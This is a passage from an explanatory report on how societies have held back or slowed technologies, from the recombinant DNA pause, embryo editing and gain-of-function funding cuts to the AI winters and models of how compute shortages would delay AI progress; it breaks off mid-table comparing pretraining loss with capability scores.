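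Monitoring helps less when the rules permit the pollution. The treaty's definition of production excludes feedstock, meaning chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. As Reimann et al. (2026) explain, countries must report this use but need not limit it. Negotiators had expected it to decline and assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use instead grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escapes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. These legal emissions may end up doing more damage than the illegal foam makers did.

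### The pause on recombinant DNA

The best-known moratorium in science concerned recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1973 the Californian biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to make it and copy it inside bacteria. Some of their colleagues feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, wrote a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

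Nobody could enforce the request, but biologists seem to have respected it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided that most of the work could resume. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would still avoid a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar rules in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The voluntary pause had lasted about seven months, though some work on tumour viruses waited several years.

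The rules affected some laboratories more than others. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory because it had no secure enough laboratory at home. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded two years earlier, assembled its insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. The rules were less strict about synthetic genes, and Genentech was the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

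On the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in 2025, people argued again about what the pause had achieved. Admirers say it showed that scientists could stop before anyone was hurt, work out precautions, and loosen them as they learned more. Critics think it mainly gave a new industry time to get started. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause. The organisers of the 1975 meeting limited it to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. When Congress considered stricter laws in 1977, biologists lobbied against them, and none passed.

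The organisers of an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 put biological weapons on the programme, which rather supports the critics on that point. But the two sides disagree more about motives than about events. Berg and his colleagues gave up experiments they wanted to do, and they could not have known how valuable or safe the technique would be, but they never set out to stop genetic engineering. Asilomar is good evidence that a small field can pause for a few months while it writes safety rules, but it gives little reason to think that scientists would give up a promising technology for good.

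### Cloned and edited babies

Human cloning looks like a technology that people have permanently given up. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and dozens of countries later outlawed it. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

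However, cloning a person would have been difficult, dangerous and not very useful. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 females to get two healthy babies, both cloned from fetal cells. The two babies they cloned from adult cells soon died. Few doctors would accept such losses among women and children even if the law allowed cloning, and most infertile couples have better options. The bans may have stopped a few reckless people, but hardly anyone was trying to evade them.

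Demand was greater for cloned embryos as a source of stem cells, and that research went ahead. American scientists obtained stem cells from cloned embryos in 2013. By then a Japanese team had found a way to make similar cells from adult tissue instead, so most laboratories no longer needed cloning, and this substitute made restraint easier, as substitutes for CFCs had.

Editing an embryo's genes is a harder test of restraint. The child would pass the change on to later generations, and a tool called CRISPR has made the editing fairly easy since 2012. Many countries already prohibited it, and in 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until it was safe and society broadly agreed. China had guidelines against it, but they carried no serious penalty.

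In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twin girls when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his children. A third gene-edited child was born the next year. A moratorium relies on colleagues to object, but several American scientists who knew of the plans did not report them publicly, and those who objected did so in private.

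In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, which left the norm stronger than it had been before the violation. Scientists around the world condemned He, and his career suffered badly. But the punishment came after three children had been born with genetic changes that nobody can undo.

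Some investors now want to try embryo editing again. In 2025 several American start-ups took it up, including Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Preventive raised about $30 million, with backing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Brian Armstrong. It said it would study whether editing could be safe before trying to create a child. In May of that year, professional societies for gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium.

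American companies can study edited embryos with private money, but they cannot get permission to start a pregnancy with one. Since late 2015 Congress has attached a clause to the annual budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering such a trial. Congress has to renew the clause every year, so, like New START, it would end if politicians failed to act. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, but the full committee put it back.

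Restraint has also required fairly little sacrifice so far, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening several embryos and choosing one without it. Only a small number of couples need editing to have a healthy child who is genetically their own. If companies learn to edit many genes safely, perhaps to lower the risk of heart disease or to raise intelligence, many more parents might want it, which would put new pressure on the bans.

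### Mirror bacteria: stopping before the technology exists

Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each main type. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and in principle they could one day assemble a whole bacterium from them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it escaped, it could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists asked funders not to support attempts to build one unless new evidence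 showed that it would be safe. They thought that building one was at least a decade away.

Some of the scientists who signed the warning had been working towards mirror cells, and one of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, dropped her project. This is better evidence of restraint than a promise from people who never meant to build a mirror cell, though only a few laboratories were interested in the first place. The scientists were also asking for much less than a halt to a profitable industry. Mirror molecules could serve most of the uses of a mirror bacterium more safely, and the scientists did not object to research on those molecules, which drug makers like because the body breaks them down slowly.

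Useful research may become harder to separate from dangerous research. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in cells, would be useful for making drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Some chemists worry that funders will restrict useful work out of fear of a distant and uncertain danger. Even if no mirror bacterium exists in 2035, it may be hard to tell whether restraint was the reason.

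### Counting technologies that people left alone

Researchers have compiled two collections of cases to find out how common restraint is. Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that restraint is more common than one would expect from governments pursuing their own interests. Katja Grace, who helped found AI Impacts, has made a similar argument. Her group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is narrower, counting a technology only if somebody expected to gain a lot from it and held back because of possible harm to others.

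This narrower definition excludes much of what people usually call restraint. If Sunstein is right that the ban on CFCs was in America's own interest, it would exclude the American government's support for the ban. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) has three finished case studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by reflecting sunlight) and trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine.

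For each case, it helps to ask whether anyone could have built the technology at the time and who would have gained from it. Three of the cases below come from Maas's list and two from AI Impacts.

| Technology | Was it feasible? | Who would have gained? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised sawmills in England, before the late 1700s | Yes, other countries had them | Mill owners |
| Project West Ford, a belt of copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals | Yes, the United States launched the needles in 1963 | The US military, until satellites did the job better |
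| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Unclear; American engineers carried a reactor on a plane but never powered one with it | Air forces, until long-range missiles arrived |
| Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | Probably, but nobody has tried it on a large scale | Much of the world, whoever paid for it |
| Infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines in 2020 | Yes, doctors already did this for flu and malaria | The public, more than the scientists who would have taken the blame for a death |

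The needles and the aircraft are weak examples because their owners soon had something better. Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb is weak for a similar reason: it was far larger than any military target required. English sawmills were feasible and profitable, but Maas says investors stayed away because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The case illustrates how much legal uncertainty can delay a technology, though it has little to do with danger.

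Geoengineering and the vaccine trials are stronger examples. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But the whole world would share that benefit, while the country that paid for it would take most of the blame if something went wrong. Any single government's incentive is therefore much smaller than the total benefit. The vaccine trials could have been valuable in 2020, when thousands of people were dying every day, but British scientists didn't begin infecting volunteers with the virus until early 2021, when vaccines were already in use.

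Few cases are left in which a technology was feasible, the people who could build it expected to profit, and concern for others stopped them for a long time. Maas says that genuine moral concern, treaty commitments or public pressure seem to have been decisive in only a few of his cases. The two collections also can't show whether restraint is common, because neither counts the technologies that people thought dangerous and built anyway, such as the hydrogen bomb.

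But it is a little unfair to the optimists to demand proof that an abandoned technology was feasible, because that proof would have to come from the research people decided not to do. People learn to make a technology work by working on it, so restraint keeps it looking impractical. If hundreds of clinics had spent thirty years trying to clone people, they might have become good at it. Opposition to geoengineering experiments is likewise part of the reason nobody knows how well geoengineering would work.

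Maas also writes that it was easier for people to hold back on their own when a technology needed many years of work with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Mirror bacteria fit the first condition well, but AI fits it badly because companies can sell each new model while they work on the next.

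## Funding cuts as natural experiments

An institution that pays for most of a technology's development can slow it by withdrawing funding, without anyone else's agreement. Cuts also give better evidence than most treaties, because governments choose which treaties to join, while researchers rarely choose to lose a grant. If a cut affects one field but not a similar one, the unaffected field shows roughly what would have happened without the cut. Economists call this a natural experiment.

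### The arithmetic of a cut

When a funder withdraws from a field, the total money falls by

funder's share of the money × part that nobody replaces.

Suppose a government pays for 60 percent of the research in a field, then withdraws all of its funding, and other funders replace half of it. Total funding then falls by 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent.

Research output usually falls by less than funding does, because researchers drop their least promising projects first. If output varies with the square root of funding, a 30 percent cut leaves √0.7, or about 84 percent, of output, a fall of about 16 percent. The square root is only an illustration, and it would be badly wrong for an all-or-nothing project such as a particle accelerator, which may produce no physics with 70 percent of its budget.

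Finding new money also takes time. If nobody replaces the government's money in the first year, output in the same example falls by 37 percent. If other funders eventually replace nine tenths of it, output ends up 3 percent lower. A study of the first two years could therefore correctly find a larger effect than a study of the whole decade, even for the same cut.

The cut reduces research by a smaller percentage worldwide than at home. If the country does 40 percent of the world's research in the field, a 16 percent fall at home reduces the world's output by about 6 percent, and by less if foreign laboratories expand. A government should look at the domestic figure if it fears losing its lead, and at the global figure if it fears the technology itself.

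### Embryonic stem cells, 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, using a method that destroyed the embryos. In August 2001 President Bush decided that the federal government would fund research on existing cell lines, but not the making or study of new ones. States, companies and charities could still fund all of this work.

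Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost because of Bush's decision. They used RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, as a comparison because it was also a 1998 breakthrough with American pioneers but was not affected by the decision. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how many later papers cited them each year. They compared American papers with foreign ones in both fields so that they would not mistake the general spread of science to other countries for an effect of the policy.

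American work that built on the early stem-cell papers was 59 percent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 there was no clear gap. Unlike other American institutions, the 25 leading universities almost fully recovered after 2003. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell below the expected level only in 2001.

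Private money was harder to use than federal money. A scientist who took both had to keep the new cell lines in a separate laboratory. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because raising the money and equipping another laboratory took so much time. State governments also promised large sums, but they made their first grants only in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

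Money alone is unlikely to explain the early shortfall. American output was already 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, although Bush announced his policy only in August of that year and papers take six months or more to appear. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put all applications on hold. Federal funding had not fallen, either. The Clinton administration had invited applications but never paid out a grant, so the field received its first federal money under Bush's policy. The policy disappointed scientists because they had expected more money and because mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines. Under the square-root rule, funding would have to fall by 83 percent to produce a 59 percent shortfall. Uncertainty and poor materials probably caused much of the shortfall.

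The comparison with foreign scientists may also exaggerate the American loss. If American output falls by 20 percent and foreign output rises by 20 percent, the ratio of American to foreign output falls by a third. Something like this may have happened. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) cites interviews in which researchers in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave them an opening.

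Vakili and colleagues counted 1,847 papers on the cells themselves from 1999 to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on the United States. American scientists accounted for 34 percent of these papers, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. This finding contradicts Furman and colleagues less than it seems to, because only 42 of the papers appeared in the first five years and the total mostly reflects the period after the recovery.

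The figures also suggest that legal limits restrained research more than the American funding limit did. Ten countries, including Germany and Italy, had laws or strong norms against much embryonic stem-cell research. They produced 25 percent of the papers on RNA interference but only 11 percent of those on embryonic stem cells. Some scientists in those countries may have disapproved of the research anyway, so the laws may not explain the whole gap. Countries with looser rules produced 54 percent of the stem-cell papers, compared with 37 percent of those on RNA interference, so the total amount of stem-cell research worldwide didn't necessarily fall.

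*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, went further and argued that Bush's policy had increased total funding by drawing in states, companies and donors. That is possible, but some of those donors might have given anyway because the field was fashionable. American work on making new cell lines, which the policy excluded from funding, did decline.

### Do companies fill the gap?

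Donors rescued stem-cell research at Harvard, but most fields have no such donors. Companies might replace public money if they expected to profit from the results. But a cut in public research could also leave companies with fewer discoveries to build on, and so lead them to invent less too.

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, using grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Committees rank the applications, and the NIH funds them roughly in order until the money runs out. Whether an application near the cut-off succeeds depends partly on luck, such as which other applications the committee happened to consider. Some areas of research therefore get more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. The researchers traced which company patents cited work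 funded by the grants.

An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more company patents, after accounting for any private research the public money displaced. More than half of those patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. Cutting funding for one use of a technology would therefore also harm other uses, and grants for permitted research would still help restricted research.

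*NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* finds that very little of the NIH money behind new medicines leads to patents that give the owner a monopoly. Companies benefit mostly indirectly, through published knowledge that foreign companies can use too. That knowledge takes years to turn into a product, so cutting basic research can do little to stop a technology that is nearly ready.

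### Dangerous viruses, 2014 and 2025

Bush limited stem-cell funding for moral reasons, but the American government has twice cut research funding explicitly for safety, both times for gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new abilities. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The teams hoped to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, but critics feared that an accident would cause one.

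In October 2014, the United States paused new funding for some gain-of-function experiments because of a series of accidents in government laboratories, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. HHS, the American health department, said the pause covered work that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the air. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reported that the government could only ask scientists with other funding to stop.

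The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect, then raised the number to 21 and later exempted 10 of them. Kawaoka told National Public Radio that he would start no new projects (Greenfieldboyce, 2014). The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such work. By early 2019, the government had approved new experiments by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. American money had supported Fouchier's work in the Netherlands, so the pause also affected research outside the United States. It delayed the best-known experiments by about four years but did not end them.

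Related work continued because the rules did not cover it. In 2016 the NIH decided that a project it funded in Wuhan, which combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, fell outside the pause because the new viruses were not likely to be more dangerous. In one of the experiments, mice with a human protein in their cells became sicker when infected with a combined virus than with the original. These viruses were too different from the virus that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. But the case illustrates a weakness of any rule based on expected results, since experiments can turn out differently than expected.

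The second cut was much broader, covering risky experiments on any infectious agent or toxin. A new oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 (CRS, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*), but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ended federal funding for this work in China and other countries without adequate oversight. It also called for a suspension at home until a new policy was ready.

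In July 2025 the NIH suspended more than 40 grants. The campaign group Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, and noted that an NIH letter listed another 172 grants for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so experts don't usually consider it a likely source of a sudden pandemic. Forty organisations protested in a letter from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) that the suspensions were harming work on treatments and tests.

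The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bars federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment. It also bars funding for creating mirror organisms, which scientists warned against in 2024. Borderline projects must go to an independent review body. Scientists may still design new organisms on a computer, provided they don't work with restricted foreign institutions.

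According to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. But universities that receive federal money for life sciences must report any privately funded gain-of-function work every year, and they can lose federal grants for up to five years if they break the rules. A large funder can therefore influence research it does not pay for, because few universities can afford to lose its other grants. It has less power over companies that have never applied for its grants, and none over Chinese laboratories funded from within China.

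Even some supporters of strict oversight dislike the policy's wording. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. It also reports that 40 projects remain suspended. Both this suspension and the 2014 pause were supposed to last only until a new policy was ready. The first policy took three years. The second took more than 14 months, although the 2025 order allowed 120 days.

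The effect of the 2025 order will be difficult to measure because so much else changed at the same time. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* notes that the NIH ended more than 2,500 grants between March and June of that year. The agency also changed its rules on foreign partners, partly out of concern about laboratory safety. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* found that grants with a foreign component in 2025 and 2026 were 38 percent below their earlier average. One of the affected projects, a tiny device for delivering drugs to arthritic joints, had nothing to do with dangerous viruses.

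### An airliner and a particle collider

Virus laboratories can often turn to another project when their funding is cut. A cut to a single huge project is simpler to study because the project either survives or doesn't.

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner. The government agreed to pay most of the development costs, eventually up to 90 percent, and chose Boeing to build the plane. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, after about $1 billion of spending. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise of sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer. Two months later the House of Representatives voted to revive the project, but Boeing said that restarting it would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused.

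Britain and France carried on with their own supersonic airliner, Concorde. A 1962 treaty with no exit clause committed them to building it, and when a new British government wanted to cancel in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 aircraft entered service, all with the two countries' national airlines. The planes burned a lot of fuel, and the United States and other countries banned supersonic passenger flights over land.

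The American funding cut therefore did not stop supersonic travel, but it did not give Europe a valuable industry either. Boeing's airliner would have faced the same costs and much of the same opposition to noise. The cut ended the American project because the aircraft was unlikely to pay for itself, so no company would replace the government's money.

The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, would have smashed protons together in a ring 87 kilometres around, with about three times the energy of its planned European rival. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion in 1993, and the government received little of the foreign money it had hoped for. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and more than 20 kilometres of tunnel had been bored.

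After Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas in 1993, many American physicists turned to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, to be built in an existing tunnel to save money, and the United States contributed $531 million. In 2012 experiments there found the Higgs boson, which the Texas machine was designed to look for and might have found years earlier. Much of the research had moved abroad, along with American money and staff.

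Some of the research planned for the cancelled Texas collider has never been done. The collider would have reached 40 trillion electronvolts, while the European one was designed for 14 trillion, and no accelerator has come close to 40 trillion since. Physicists could use the European collider to find the Higgs boson, but more than thirty years after the cancellation, they still have no alternative for exploring those higher energies.

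### The AI winters

Funding fell in both AI winters, so they seem to offer direct evidence of how funding cuts affect AI.

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who did not work on AI, to assess the field. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had had the impact its researchers had promised. Programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. The council cut its support, and substantial research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Edinburgh had to end work on Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

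American funding became scarcer too. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a clear military purpose, and the department's research agency, later called DARPA, grew stricter about results. In 1976 it ended a five-year speech recognition programme, although one of the systems could by then recognise about 1,000 words.

Cheap research survived best. Edinburgh's researchers kept developing Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and Geoffrey Hinton finished his doctorate there on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models. He then found work in the United States. Work on speech recognition continued at IBM, which had its own money and computers. Its researchers treated speech as a statistical problem, an approach that later dominated the field.

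Funding recovered in the early 1980s, when companies became excited about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Japan launched a large national computing project in 1982, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. But expert systems were costly to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, because ordinary machines could do the same work for less. DARPA cut its spending on AI at about the same time. Research on neural networks again continued with other funding, including at the telephone company AT&T, where Yann LeCun trained them to read handwritten digits.

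In both winters, disappointing results came before most of the cuts. Lighthill's critics, including the American AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought he had misunderstood the field, and quarrels within the Edinburgh department may have made its funding easier to cut. But the limits Lighthill described were real. Even large budgets in the 1980s did not make expert systems reliable, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle.

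The later success of neural networks supports this view. The program that won many researchers over to neural networks in 2012 relied on a huge collection of labelled pictures and two fast graphics chips made for video games. AI researchers had neither in 1973. The makers of games and ordinary computers had paid for most of the progress in chips, and cuts to AI grants did not slow that progress. Few people worked on neural networks during the lean years, so more money might still have produced better methods sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner.

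### Which cuts had the most effect

Cuts were most effective when one funder paid for nearly everything, the work needed expensive equipment, and no rival could take it over. Congress could end the American airliner and the Texas collider with a vote because neither project could have produced anything useful with only part of its budget. Expensive projects are also hard to restart, as Boeing's estimate in 1971 suggests. Stem-cell research needed much less money, so a few rich universities could replace the lost funding. Competition from a rival mattered most in particle physics, where CERN took over much of the research but not the work at the highest energies.

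Most of these cuts had little to do with safety. Congress cancelled the collider because of its cost, the British council cut AI funding because the results were poor, and Bush objected to destroying embryos. Fear of harm was one of several reasons for cancelling the airliner. It was the main official reason only for the limits on virus research.

The motive for a cut affects how much it achieves. When a funder leaves because a technology has disappointed it, other funders have usually noticed the same problems, so they replace little of the money. Output then falls a long way, partly because the technology was failing anyway. A cut made for safety is more likely to hit a technology that works, or soon will, and other funders have more reason to step in. The airliner and the AI winters therefore make cuts look more powerful than they would be against a promising technology. Stem cell research,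 where the American shortfall lasted about six years, is a better guide because scientists badly wanted to do the work and had other funders to turn to.

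## How far less money and fewer chips would slow AI

During the AI winters, a researcher could keep working with a university post and a modest computer, but frontier developers today need huge numbers of chips. Anthropic, for example, spends more than half its budget on compute. A lasting shortage of money or chips would therefore slow AI, but how much depends on whether researchers could keep finding better methods with less compute.

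### From money to capability

Developers turn money into capability by buying or renting chips, hiring researchers and paying for data. They use some of the chips to train the next model and others to test new methods. The gains from extra compute and better methods multiply. Suppose a developer has four times as much compute as a year ago, and its methods now need only a sixth as much to get the same result. Its new model will be as good as one trained with last year's methods on 24 times last year's compute. This combined measure of compute and methods is called effective compute.

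The number of years effective compute takes to grow 1,000-fold is

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(yearly compute growth × yearly efficiency growth).

| | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in both | 4-fold | 6-fold | 2.2 |
| Less compute, research unaffected | 1.25-fold | 6-fold | 3.4 |
| Less compute, research slows too | 1.25-fold | 2-fold | 7.5 |

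These inputs are illustrative. The first row is close to some recent estimates, and 1.25 is a guess at what a flat budget might buy as chips improve. The shortage would delay progress by little more than a year if research carried on as before, but by more than five years if research slowed as well.

A one-off loss of chips delays a developer much less than slower growth does. At the pace in the first row, a developer that lost half its chips and then resumed its old growth would fall behind by less than three months. Losing nine tenths of them would put it about nine months behind. When growth itself slows, the delay gets longer every year.

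### Does better research need more chips?

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To find how much capability compute adds by itself, they compared models within families that Meta had trained by the same methods but with different amounts of compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. By their central estimate, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute is slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.

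Frontier models were gaining 0.55 points a year on this scale. Ho and colleagues calculate that the models would still have gained about 0.3 points a year with training compute held fixed, so freezing compute would have removed a little under half of the progress. But the researchers had only three model families to work with, and these gave efficiency gains ranging from 1-fold to 50-fold a year. They also assumed that better methods help small and large models equally, and that researchers would have found the same methods during a freeze.

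Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make nearly the opposite assumption about research. They forecast a model's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would take. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and new methods come from experiments that need compute. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a period of adjustment,

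growth in efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experimental compute,

where λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of efficiency too. It also halves the growth of time horizons, because these had grown at a steady exponential rate alongside compute since 2019. Under this rule, the fall in compute growth in the table, from 4-fold to 1.25-fold, would stretch the 1,000-fold gain from 2.2 years to 13.5.

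Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implied. It would reach 80 percent reliability on such tasks seven years later than the old trend implied. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown starts.

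As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both, as the theory predicts, but the rise levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that levelling is real, the delays would be longer, and AI would become able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

The model assumes that only compute limits research, which is its weak point. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to it, halving compute growth slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50, so including them barely changed the result. Companies short of chips might also try harder to use compute efficiently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, predicts that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat,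 but that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

AI has improved faster than the old trend predicted. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of 39 minutes. At that paper's doubling time of 218 days, the best models would have reached about three hours by April 2026. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, introduced that month, could work for at least 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure. The compute model's forecast dates are therefore probably too late, but its explanation of how a shortage causes delay could still be right.

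### Methods that pay off only at scale

Better methods may also depend on compute because some of them help large models far more than small ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found this effect negligible in its data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues doubted that finding and tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade.

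Most of the inventions made little difference. The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap was about 350-fold at 2023 training budgets, or somewhat more with the transformer's later refinements.

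A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data also helped large models most. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this rule and the transformer together. If compute had stayed at its 2012 level, most of that benefit would not have appeared. Researchers might also have missed the value of these advances, because an invention that is valuable at large scale can look mediocre in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow how quickly algorithms improve.

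However, their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolated from models far smaller than frontier ones. Better tuning might also have narrowed the LSTM's disadvantage. They also did not test changes in training data, which may matter more than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public datasets and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. At small scale, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 1.9-fold a year, close to the rate for slow research in the last row of the table. Models trained with far more compute may have gained more.

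Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many methods depend on scale but thinks this inflates estimates of progress only slightly. He imagines a company that trains a model with three times as much compute as last year's and finds that its methods have become about three times as efficient. If it had tested the new methods at last year's scale, it might have measured a 2.5-fold gain instead. Compute grows too little in a single year for the two measurements to differ much. His numbers are invented, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.

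Both arguments can be right, because the transformer's gains built up over many years of growing budgets, whereas Davidson is considering the next year or two. A short freeze on compute would then slow algorithmic progress only a little, but a decade-long freeze could slow it a great deal.

### What Anthropic's figures add

In late 2026, during a debate about how to pace AI development, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released his company's record of pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts ordinary text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic with the same record for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He pointed out that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success.

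IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reproduces his comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

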